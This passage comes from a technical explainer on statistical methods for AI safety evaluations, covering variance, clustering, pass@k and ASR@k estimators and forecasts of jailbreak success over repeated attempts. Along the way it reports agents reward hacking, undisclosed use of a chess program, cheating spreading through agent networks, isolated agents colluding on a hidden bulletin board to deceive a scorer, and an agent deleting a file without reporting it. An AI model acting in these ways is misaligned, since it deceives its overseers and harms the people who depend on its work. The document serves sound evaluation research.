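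The mean of a discrete score measures expected harm only if the levels have explicit harm weights, and those weights need to be justified. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and that 14 of those gave a principled justification. They cite StrongREJECT as an example of a scale that rests on its designers' judgement. They ask benchmark designers to state whether the levels are equal steps, grow by a power law or mark catastrophic thresholds, and they point to established severity scales for software vulnerabilities and physical injuries. They also show how to convert failure rates into money, and estimate a medium-sized platform's annual liability at around $10,000 under typical assumptions about severity.

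Any set of weights can be disputed, but averaging the raw ratings also assumes equal steps between them without defending that choice. A sensible compromise is to try several sets of weights and report whether the ranking changes. Weights that rise steeply with severity make the estimate noisier. If a model scores 5 in one run per 1,000, and a 5 has a weight of 1,000, those runs contribute 1 to the expected harm per run. In a test of 1,000 runs, the standard error of that contribution is also about 1. The noise gets worse when severity has no practical upper limit.

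### What a small number of possible values does to an estimate

With n binary runs, the observed failure rate can only be a multiple of 1/n. Ten runs can give 0% or 10% but nothing in between. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests per model, so the smallest difference they could find between two attacks on the same model was 2 percentage points, which is one request.

This can have odd effects on release rules. Suppose a developer releases a model if its observed failure rate is at most 1%, and its true failure probability is exactly 1%.

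| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 199 | 1 | 41% |
| 200 | 2 | 68% |

Going from 99 runs to 100 doubles the chance of passing, because a single failure is 1.01% of 99 runs, which fails, but exactly 1% of 100, which passes. A developer could exploit this by choosing a convenient number of runs, so a release rule should fix both the number of runs and the number of failures allowed.

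Graded scores let the mean move in finer steps, but they don't make the estimate equally precise. With one response to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and the five-level judge, the mean moves in steps of about 0.0008. Souly and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the mean is accurate only to within about 0.046 with 90% confidence, so its third decimal place is noise.

Rounding individual scores can also matter. Souly and colleagues adjusted ratings from the two-rating version, rounded them to five levels, and trained the five-level judge on the results. A score of 0.625 is halfway between the levels 0.5 and 0.75, so the rounding convention could determine whether similar responses later count as harmful at a threshold of 0.75.

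The median requires only that scores can be ordered, but on a coarse scale it can stay the same after large changes in the scores and then jump after a small one. With binary scores it stays at zero until half the runs fail, so a model that fails 49% of the time will usually have the same median as one that never fails. Souly and colleagues used the median of five people's ratings as their human score for each response. If three people give a 1 and two give a 5, the median is 1. If one of the three changes their rating to 5, the median jumps to 5, while the mean rises from 2.6 to 3.4.

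The mean may be a score that no run can receive. Readers are unlikely to be misled by a failure rate of 1.1%, because they know that a single run either fails or doesn't. Average ratings are easier to misread. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings about its own situation at 4.4 out of 7 on average, where 4 is neutral. That suggests mild contentment throughout, and Anthropic's report that the model's views were highly consistent across interviews supports this reading. But the average alone could also have come from a model that answered 7 in 40% of interviews and gave lower ratings, averaging about 2.7, in the rest.

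## Runs that do not share one distribution

Most evaluations average runs that have different chances of failing. The chance varies between prompts, sometimes even when they differ only slightly. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being tested on its ability to play chess, and in all 20 runs the model used a chess program without disclosing it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", asking the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five runs. The chance of failure can also vary between batches of runs, because an evaluator may change a setting halfway through, the provider may update the model, or the servers may be busier on some days.

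The sample mean is still an unbiased estimate of an average of all these failure probabilities, because the proof does not require them to be equal. But that average may not be useful. Suppose a provider updates a model after 600 of 1,000 runs, and the update lowers the failure probability from 2% to 0.5%. The expected sample mean is 1.4%, which does not match the failure rate of either version.

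### Variance within and between prompts

Draw a prompt at random, run it once and call the score X. The prompt's failure probability p is then random too. The law of total variance splits the variance of X into two parts:

Var(X) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The within-prompt part, W = E[p(1 − p)], is the average variance of a single run once the prompt is known. The between-prompt part, B = Var(p), measures how much the failure probability varies between prompts. Since Var(p) = E[p²] − (E[p])², the two add up to E[p] × (1 − E[p]), which is the variance a run would have if every prompt had failure probability E[p]. In the running example, W is 0.00598, B is 0.00488 and the sum is 0.01086.

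The split matters once the evaluator repeats a prompt. All n runs on a prompt share its p, so averaging them divides W by n but leaves B alone. Averaging over m independently drawn prompts then divides everything by m:

Var(sample mean) = B/m + W/(m × n).

This variance is correct for the population target. For the fixed-benchmark target, the B term disappears because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same prompts. Treating all the runs as one binomial sample gives a variance that is wrong for both targets.

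| Calculation | Variance | Standard error in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-benchmark target | W/(mn) | 0.24 points |
| All runs pooled as one binomial | (W + B)/(mn) | 0.33 points |
| Population target | B/m + W/(mn) | 0.74 points |

The evaluator can estimate both correct standard errors from the failure counts. Here, three prompts had six, four and one failures, and the other 97 had none. For the population target, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 prompt averages divided by √100, which is 0.72 points. For the fixed-benchmark target, the evaluator sums observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/(n − 1) over the prompts, divides by m² and takes the square root, which gives 0.25 points. This calculation needs at least two runs per prompt.

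*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which half the prompts have p = 0 and half have p = 1. Every repetition of the full set scores exactly 50%, so the estimate for the fixed benchmark has no sampling error. With 100 prompts and ten runs each, the pooled formula would give a standard error of 1.6 points, but the correct figure for new prompts is 5 points.

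Ye cites a study of repeated code-writing tests by Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the problems tested and about half as wide for new ones. Both errors would be exactly a factor of two if, for example, differences between problems accounted for three quarters of the variance and each problem had five runs.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, to show how the pooled formula understates the standard error as runs accumulate. With 20 attempts per task, the standard error for the task population was 7.3 points, but the pooled formula gave 2.5. As attempts increased to 100 per task, the pooled figure kept shrinking, while the correct one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

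Neither formula can account for a weakness that the sample missed. If 2% of a large collection of prompts are bad, about 13% of random draws of 100 prompts will contain no bad ones. In those cases, the evaluator would typically see about one failure in 1,000 runs and report a failure rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, although the rate across the whole collection is 1.1%.

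### Prompts that come in groups

The formula for the population target assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts independently. Safety prompts often come in groups instead, such as five wordings of one request or the same request in several languages. If a model fails on one wording, it will probably fail on others, so five wordings provide less information than five unrelated requests.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for such data. Take each prompt's average score minus the overall mean, add up these differences within each group, square each group's total, and add up the squares. Then

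clustered standard error = √(sum of squared group totals) / m.

A clustered standard error adds up the differences from the mean within each group before squaring, so it grows when prompts in a group tend to be above or below the mean together. If the prompts in a group are unrelated, their differences tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Suppose the 100 prompts in the running example are 20 requests in five wordings each, and the prompts with six and four failures are wordings of the same request. The standard error for new requests rises from 0.72 to 0.97 points. Larger corrections are possible. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests:

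| Test | What forms a group | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group. The correlation between two runs on the same randomly drawn prompt is B/(W + B), or 0.45 in the running example. By the formula for repeated verdicts from a judge, ten runs with that correlation give about as much information as two independent runs. The 1,000 runs therefore give about as much information about the population target as 200 runs, each on a separate prompt.

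The same reasoning applies when tasks are grouped into scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu organise agent tests into scenarios such as banking support or retail, tasks within each scenario, and attempts at each task. Across five business scenarios, a Qwen model's success rates ranged from 46% to 64% and averaged 52%. If these five scenarios are the only ones of interest, the reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for that average. The standard error rises to about 3.3 points, based on the spread among the five, if they are treated as a sample of business work in general, and that figure is valid only if the scenarios were drawn at random.

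Averages over scenarios also hide changes in opposite directions. After further training, the model's success rate in banking support rose by 14.5 points, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops are probably due to chance. A safety team should still look at them, because the average can improve even if the model has become weaker on a few prompts.

### More prompts or more runs

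For a fixed number of runs, the formula B/m + W/(mn) gives a simple answer. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, and the first falls with every extra prompt. An evaluator who wants the population target should therefore use as many prompts as possible and run each one once. With 1,000 runs and prompts like those in the running example, the difference is large:

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error for the population target |
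|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.74 points |
| 500 | 2 | 0.40 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.33 points |

In practice, a good prompt usually costs far more than a run, because someone has to write and check it. If a prompt costs c and a run costs r, the standard error for a given budget is smallest at about

n = √((c/r) × (W/B)) runs per prompt.

Suppose a prompt costs $10 and a run costs 10 cents. Then the best number of runs per prompt, n, is about 11. A budget of $2,000 buys 180 prompts with 11 runs each, for a standard error of 0.55 points. With the same budget, the standard error would be 0.74 points for 198 prompts with one run each and 0.70 points for 100 prompts with 100 runs each.

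The evaluator doesn't know W and B beforehand but can estimate them from an earlier test or a small trial with repeated runs. Miller advises repeating each question until W/n is much smaller than B, since further repeats then barely reduce the variance. In an example with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one answer, four reduce it by half, and no number reduces it by more than two thirds.

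These calculations apply only to the average. One run per prompt gives almost no information about which prompts are dangerous, so an evaluator who also cares about the worst prompt or about repeated attempts needs many runs on each prompt, even if that makes the estimate of the mean less precise.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce W, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature, because the change can shift the average. Suppose a model gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time on every prompt in a test with one-word answers. At temperature zero it would always give the safe answer, and the measured failure rate would be zero.

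To compare two models, it helps to give both the same prompts and analyse the difference on each one. Suppose a new version has half the failure probability of the old one on every prompt in the running example. The true difference is 0.55 points. If each version ran on its own random draw of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.84 points. With shared prompts it is 0.47, because a prompt that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Even with this smaller standard error, 100 prompts aren't enough to establish an improvement on new prompts.

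### Unequal numbers of runs and weights that match use

Evaluators often end up with more runs on some prompts than on others. For example, a NIST analysis of cheating by AI agents reused historical data in which the number of samples could differ between tasks and models. The plain average over all runs gives more weight to prompts with more runs. In the running example, this is why 40 extra runs on each bad prompt raised the average from 1.1% to 4.7%. The weighting can also distort comparisons, because two models with identical failure probabilities will get different scores if one had more runs on the hard prompts.

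In the extreme case, some problems get no runs at all. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, because of infrastructure issues. If a model scored 70% on those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. That range could be wide enough to change a ranking, and the missing problems may well differ from the rest.

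Averaging within each prompt first lets the evaluator choose the weights separately from the numbers of runs. Give prompt i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one, and estimate

w_1 × (observed rate on prompt 1) + … + w_m × (observed rate on prompt m).

If the weights and numbers of runs are fixed in advance, this is an unbiased estimate of the weighted average of the p_i. Its variance on those prompts is the sum of w_i² × p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i, where n_i is the number of runs on prompt i. For a given total number of runs, the evaluator can minimize this variance by making n_i proportional to w_i × √(p_i(1 − p_i)). In the running example, each bad prompt would get about 122 of the 1,000 runs and each safe prompt about eight. The standard error for the fixed-benchmark target would fall from 0.24 to 0.13 points.

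The evaluator can't know which prompts produce failures without testing them. A small first round can guide how many runs each prompt gets in the second. The estimate should use only second-round scores, so that lucky or unlucky early scores don't bias it. Prompts with no failures in the first round still need runs in the second, because skipping them would mean assuming they never fail when their failures may only be rare.

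Weights can also make a test better reflect actual use. Suppose prompts like the two bad ones make up 2% of the test but only 0.1% of what users send. The weighted failure rate is then 0.15%. If they make up 10% of what users send, it is 5.1%. The plain average of 1.1% would be far too high in the first case and far too low in the second. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

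However, heavy weights make the estimate less certain. If one prompt stands for half of all traffic and 99 others share the rest equally, the weighted average is about as uncertain for new prompts as an unweighted average over four prompts. The developer should then write many more prompts of the common type. Weights taken from past traffic also go out of date, especially if attackers discover a weakness and start sending prompts that used to be rare.

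### Runs that share a disturbance

The standard errors so far assume that runs are independent once the prompt is known. A busy server can break that assumption by affecting many runs in the same way. Suppose conditions on each day shift the failure rate by a random amount with variance S, and the evaluator spreads the runs on every prompt evenly over b days. This adds S/b to the variance of the sample mean, no matter how many runs there are per day.

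For example, suppose the failure rate in the running example varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If all 1,000 runs take place on one day, the standard error for the fixed-benchmark target on a typical day is 0.56 points instead of 0.24. Doing a hundred times as many runs that day would reduce it only to 0.50, while spreading the original 1,000 runs over five days would reduce it to 0.33.

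Anthropic measured how much infrastructure affects test results for programming agents. Under its strictest setting, the software stopped any run that exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of runs ended in an infrastructure error. Allowing three times the specified resources cut this to 2.1% without clearly changing the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost four because agents could now use memory-intensive approaches, such as installing large software packages. On a second test, with 227 problems and ten runs on each, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

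Anthropic notes that simple binomial intervals on such tests already span one or two percentage points, and that these infrastructure effects add to that uncertainty. It recommends running public tests at several times of day and on several days, and advises scepticism about leads of less than three percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Spreading runs over several days averages over changes in load, but it doesn't remove the effect of a memory limit that is the same every day. Such a limit changes p itself, so the evaluator has to report it as a test condition.

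Large differences between repetitions don't prove that runs share a disturbance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If p is the chance of solving a task, an average p(1 − p) of 0.11 across 500 independent tasks is enough to produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that average is less than half the largest possible value. Ordinary run-to-run noise could therefore explain a spread of that size. To detect a shared disturbance, an evaluator would have to compare the spread between batches with the spread that independent runs should produce.

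Agents that can see one another's work are a more serious case. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of agents would mean that such a network provides only about as much information as five independent runs. The evaluator should therefore treat the whole network as one group and repeat the experiment with many networks.

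Sharing also changes the quantity being estimated. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. A test of isolated agents, however precise, would greatly underestimate cheating in such teams.

Evaluators can't always assume that isolation between runs works. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Counting those runs as 1,200 independent observations would have made evaluators far too confident in the result.

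### What an average over 25 scenarios describes

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of leading models. For reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

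Such an average describes those 25 scenarios, each weighted 4%. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would score exactly 4.0% each time Gray Swan repeated the test with the same scenarios. If each repeat used a new set of similar scenarios, its score would have a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, but its meaning depends on whether the calculation allows for a different choice of scenarios. Scenarios in the same environment may also produce similar behaviour, in which case the 25 provide less information than 25 independent scenarios would.

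Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and keep them private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the scores more trustworthy for comparing models. The gap between 0.8% and the 62.8% that Faisal reports for Gemini 3.8 Flash is so large that it is very unlikely to depend on the choice of scenarios. The gap between 4.1% and 8.0% is much less certain to hold with different scenarios. Since both models faced the same tasks, the best way to check it would be to compare their results scenario by scenario.

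The average is weaker evidence about how often an agent will cheat in a particular job. Suppose four of the 25 scenarios resemble a company's work, and a model cheats in 20% of runs on those four and in 1.1% on the rest. Its published score would be 4.1%, about a fifth of its rate in the scenarios that resemble the company's work. Weighting the scenarios equally also ignores severity. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A company might reasonably worry more about this than about an agent that tampers with its own test score. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes the results for each model and environment, so companies can give most weight to the environments closest to their own.

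## The chance of at least one failure in repeated use

If a user can resend a refused request until the model complies, the at-least-one-failure probability matters more than the average. For k independent runs on a prompt with failure probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a model has a p = 1% chance of failing on each run, it has about a 60% chance of failing at least once in 90 runs. For a set of prompts, the quantity to estimate is the average chance of at least one failure across the prompts.

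The chance of at least one failure in k runs is the same measure as pass@k in capability tests, except that pass@k counts successes. Researchers who study attacks call it ASR@k, for attack success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k for Codex, an early OpenAI model that solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. Milletarì and Kundu also discuss a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If success means behaving safely, the chance of at least one failure is one minus pass^k.

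### Two opposite errors from one curve

As p rises, 1 − (1 − p)^k climbs steeply and then flattens, because raising p adds little once a prompt is almost certain to fail at least once in k runs. With k = 20, going from p = 0 to p = 0.1 adds 88 percentage points, while going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 11. A curve that flattens like this is concave, so by Jensen's inequality, if p varies, the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k is lower than its value at the average p. Evaluators can make two errors here, in opposite directions.

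One mistake is to put each prompt's observed failure rate into the formula. The observed rate varies around p by chance, so this plug-in estimate is too low on average. For a prompt with p = 0.1, the chance of a failure in five runs is 41%, but the plug-in estimate from ten runs averages 35%.

The other mistake is to average over the prompts first and put the overall mean into the formula. This ignores real differences between prompts, so the result is too high. Both errors are visible in the running example, with 98 prompts at p = 0.001, two at p = 0.5 and ten runs on each:

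| Method, for k = 20 | At-least-one-failure probability |
|---|---|
| True value | 3.9% |
| Formula applied to each prompt's observed rate, then averaged | 2.9% on average |
| Formula applied to the overall mean of 1.1% | 19.8% |

The pooled calculation in effect spreads the failures of two bad prompts over all 100. Its result, 19.8%, is correct for the even model, in which every prompt has p = 0.011, but five times too high here. More runs per prompt reduce the first error but not the second, since the formula gives 19.8% even when the evaluator knows the mean exactly. The pooled figure is still useful as a ceiling, because no set of prompts with the same mean can have a higher probability of at least one failure.

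### An unbiased estimate when k is at most n

Suppose c of the n runs on a prompt were failures. Chen and colleagues estimate the at-least-one-failure probability as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no failure. Any k of the runs are themselves k independent runs, and all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of clean choices therefore has that expected value too, which makes the estimate unbiased.

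With one failure in ten runs and k = 5, the fraction is 126/252 and the unbiased estimate is 0.50, because five runs drawn at random from the ten include the failure half the time. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41. If p is 0.1, the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the unbiased estimate is too high. But about 35% of ten-run tests at p = 0.1 show no failures, and both methods then give zero. To be correct on average, the unbiased estimator has to give higher values in the other tests.

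Chen and colleagues attribute the plug-in's bias to the fact that it in effect draws k runs with replacement, so the same clean run can count several times. They found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The bias also depends on n, so a model can look riskier just because someone tested it more. At p = 0.1 and k = 5, the plug-in estimate averages 35% after ten runs and 40% after 100.

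A simpler unbiased method is to run each prompt exactly k times and take the share of prompts that fail at least once. In the running example, three of the 100 prompts failed at least once in ten runs, so the estimate for k = 10 is 3.0%, which matches the true value. For smaller k, using all n runs is more precise. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), Chen and colleagues' estimator has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator when the failure count is binomial.

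To save money, evaluators sometimes stop testing a prompt after its first failure. The simpler method still works, because stopping early doesn't change whether the prompt failed within k runs. But Chen and colleagues' estimator needs the number of failures in a fixed number of runs, which early stopping doesn't provide.

### Which runs count as repeats

The binomial assumption requires the runs on a prompt to be independent and to have the same failure probability p. The sample mean stays unbiased without independence, but this estimator does not. Suppose p = 0.1 and a caching fault makes the software return the first response ten times. The evaluator's estimate for k = 10 then averages 10%, because the ten runs contain a failure only if the first response is a failure. A user who gets ten fresh responses has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure.

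The formula also assumes that users repeat a request without learning anything from the answers, which may not be true. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explicitly exclude attempts that depend on earlier ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, points out that near-duplicate attempts, independent variations and adaptive attempts each produce a different curve. It advises evaluators to choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report the results for all of them, so that they can't pick a favourable point afterwards.

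The temperature setting matters more for retries than for single runs. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100 attempts. The higher temperature helps with many attempts because more varied responses give more chances of a success. If users can raise the temperature, a safety test run at a low temperature may badly understate what they can get by retrying.

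### How the risk grows across many prompts

On a single prompt, the chance of staying clean shrinks exponentially. At p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 runs and 0.004% after 1,000. Averages over many prompts usually change much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. In most cases, the negative logarithm of the average at-least-one probability was close to

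a × k^(−b),

which is called a power law. Once the average is near 1, its negative logarithm is almost the same as the share of prompts that are still clean.

This happens because the prompts still clean after k runs are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of prompts with p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b, the share still clean shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still clean after k runs is exactly 1/(k + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the distribution of p itself follows one near zero. One version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was an exception to the power law. It failed at least once on every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts. They explain that it had no group of very resistant prompts, so its average rose faster than any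 power law predicts.

At large k, the result depends mostly on prompts with a small p, so an evaluator should allocate runs differently. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for large samples, the best number of runs on a prompt is proportional to √(p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)). With k = 1, this is the rule for estimating the mean, which gave each bad prompt in the running example about 122 of 1,000 runs. With k = 20, the bad prompts get practically none, because they will almost certainly fail within 20 runs and nearly all the uncertainty is about the other 98 prompts.

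Rankings of attacks can also change with k, the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the same model. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate with 15 attempts.

Yang gives an example from mathematics. A model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After further training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. The average success rate on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from two to one. Safety training could likewise lower the average failure rate while spreading failures over more prompts.

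A graph alone can't establish such a reversal, because estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same runs and so tend to be wrong together. Separate error bars for each k can't establish that two curves cross either. Yang therefore requires simultaneous evidence that one model is ahead at a smaller k and behind at a larger one. Of nine publicly available trained models, tested with standard limits on response length, only one met this requirement. It did so narrowly, and the result did not hold after a correction for testing nine models.

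### When k is larger than n

Chen and colleagues' formula is undefined when k is larger than n, because it is impossible to choose, for example, 20 runs from ten. No other unbiased estimator can replace it, by the theorem that only polynomials of degree n or less can be estimated without bias. Even a biased estimator may not solve the problem, because the data may not be enough to determine the answer.

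Suppose an evaluator draws many prompts at random and runs each one once, and 10% of the runs fail. Every prompt might have p = 0.1, or a tenth of the prompts might have p = 1 and the rest p = 0. Running each prompt once can't distinguish these cases, however many prompts the evaluator tests. Yet the probability of at least one failure in k = 10 runs of a randomly drawn prompt is 65% in the first case and 10% in the second.

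A second run on each prompt would separate these two cases, but not the following pair:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | 0 on half the prompts, 0.2 on half | 0.05 on 80% of prompts, 0.3 on 20% |
| No failures in two runs | 82% | 82% |
| One failure in two runs | 16% | 16% |
| Two failures in two runs | 2% | 2% |
| At least one failure in 100 runs | 50% | 99.5% |

For both models, the average of p is 0.1 and the average of p² is 0.02, and two runs per prompt reveal only these two averages. More generally, Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that with n runs on each randomly drawn prompt, the failure counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The probability of at least one failure in k runs depends on the averages up to p^k, so the counts determine it for every k up to n. For every larger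 k, there are two distributions of p that produce identical counts but different probabilities of at least one failure.

The first half follows from the earlier result that every polynomial in p of degree n or less has an unbiased estimator, since averaging that estimator over many prompts gives the polynomial's average. For the second half, Singh and Singh start with a uniform distribution of p and add a small ripple that doesn't change the average of any polynomial of degree n or less. The chance of each failure count is such a polynomial, so the ripple leaves it unchanged, but it changes the probability of at least one failure for every k above n.

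In another example with 64 runs per prompt, an even spread of p and a carefully chosen finite set of values give the same distribution of failure counts. But as more runs are added, the share of prompts with no failures eventually shrinks as a power law for the even spread and exponentially for the finite set. Without further assumptions, we can't even tell from the counts which kind of curve applies.

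One exception to the theorem is when two runs on the same prompt always agree, however many prompts the evaluator tests. Every prompt must then have p = 0 or p = 1, so the chance of at least one failure is known for every k. The theorem also assumes that prompts are drawn from a wider population. On a fixed benchmark, the evaluator could eventually learn each prompt's p from its failure count by repeating the test.

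Singh and Singh examined how much this matters in practice, using public data with 10,000 attempts on each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They treated the observed success rates as the true ones and calculated which values for k = 1,000 would be compatible with 16 or 64 attempts per problem, given an unlimited supply of similar problems. The event in these data is a correct answer, but the mathematics is the same for failures.

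| Problems and model | At least one success in 1,000 | Range left open by 16 attempts | Range left open by 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.4% to 99.997% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

The CodeContests row is the most relevant to safety because the model never solved 87 of its 140 problems, and most prompts in a safety test likewise rarely or never produce a failure. Sixteen attempts leave the result uncertain by a factor of more than two. In the second row, the share of problems the model would not solve in 1,000 attempts could be from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of about 2,600. That range matters to someone counting the prompts that never produce a failure, but for a release decision, failures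 on 92.4% of prompts are about as bad as failures on 99.997%.

The narrow ranges for 64 attempts assume that the evaluator knows the exact chance of every failure count, which would require far more problems than these sets contain. The ranges also depend on details of the distribution, so there is no simple rule for how many runs are enough. When Singh and Singh varied only the easy tasks in an artificial set of 128, keeping the nine hardest fixed, the relative width of the range after 64 attempts changed by a factor of more than 10^16.

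### Forecasts that assume a shape

Estimating a single number for k above n requires an assumption about how p is distributed. The older approach fits a power law to the results for small k and extends the line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points used to fit the line come from the same runs and differ in precision, and that the early part of a curve may be a poor guide to the rest. For example, suppose the share of clean prompts after k runs is 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1. Up to ten runs, this looks like 1/k, but at 10,000 runs the second term is 40 times as large as the first.

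Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta-binomial model, the one behind shrinkage, to the failure counts. Their forecasts were closer to results from 10,000 attempts per problem than earlier methods were. Feng and colleagues built a similar method called SABER. It rests on the same assumption, a single beta distribution of failure probabilities, with parameters a and b. For large k, the share of clean prompts then shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). The evaluator estimates a from the counts and extends the share observed after n runs:

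forecast for k runs = 1 − (1 − share of prompts that failed within n runs) × (n/k)^a.

If 60% of prompts failed within 100 runs and a is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they used 100 attempts per request to forecast the result for 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the per-prompt plug-in. In one case the true value was 75.2%, SABER gave 74.3% and the plug-in gave 63.4%. The plug-in was never above the true value, as expected from Jensen's inequality.

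This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The plug-in is a weak baseline because it assigns zero risk to every request that had no failures in 100 attempts. The true values were all between 72% and 100%, and the forecasts extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data. Singh and Singh's data give some independent support. On all four sets of problems, beta-binomial forecasts from 64 attempts were within about four percentage points of the best estimates for 1,000 attempts. The forecast share of unsolved GSM8K problems was about 200 times too low, but the actual share was only 0.2%.

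The method can fail badly when most prompts have a failure probability too low for a short test to detect. Fitting a beta distribution to the running example's failure counts gives a value of about 0.011 for a.

| Runs per prompt | SABER forecast from ten runs | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% | 64% |

Under the fitted distribution, nearly all the clean prompts are almost perfectly safe, but 98 prompts actually have p = 0.001, and most of those will fail within 1,000 runs. The evaluator could not tell this from the ten-run data. This example is invented, but a real model could quite plausibly have a faint weakness across many prompts, and safety teams extrapolate to find this kind of risk.

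### Bounds that assume no shape

One can also report the range of values consistent with the data. Singh and Singh's simplest bound uses only q, the share of prompts that stayed clean in n runs. More runs can't lower the probability of at least one failure, so its value for n runs, 1 − q, is a lower bound for any larger k. The probability is highest if all prompts have the same p. The clean share after k runs is then q^(k/n), which gives an upper bound of 1 − q^(k/n).

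In the running example, three of 100 prompts failed within ten runs. If the 100 prompts are a random draw from a wider population, a 95% confidence interval for the share of that population that would fail within ten runs is 0.6% to 8.5%. The bounds on the share that would fail at least once in 20 runs are then 0.6% and 16%, which might still be useful. For 1,000 runs, the bounds are 0.6% and 99.99%, which give almost no information.

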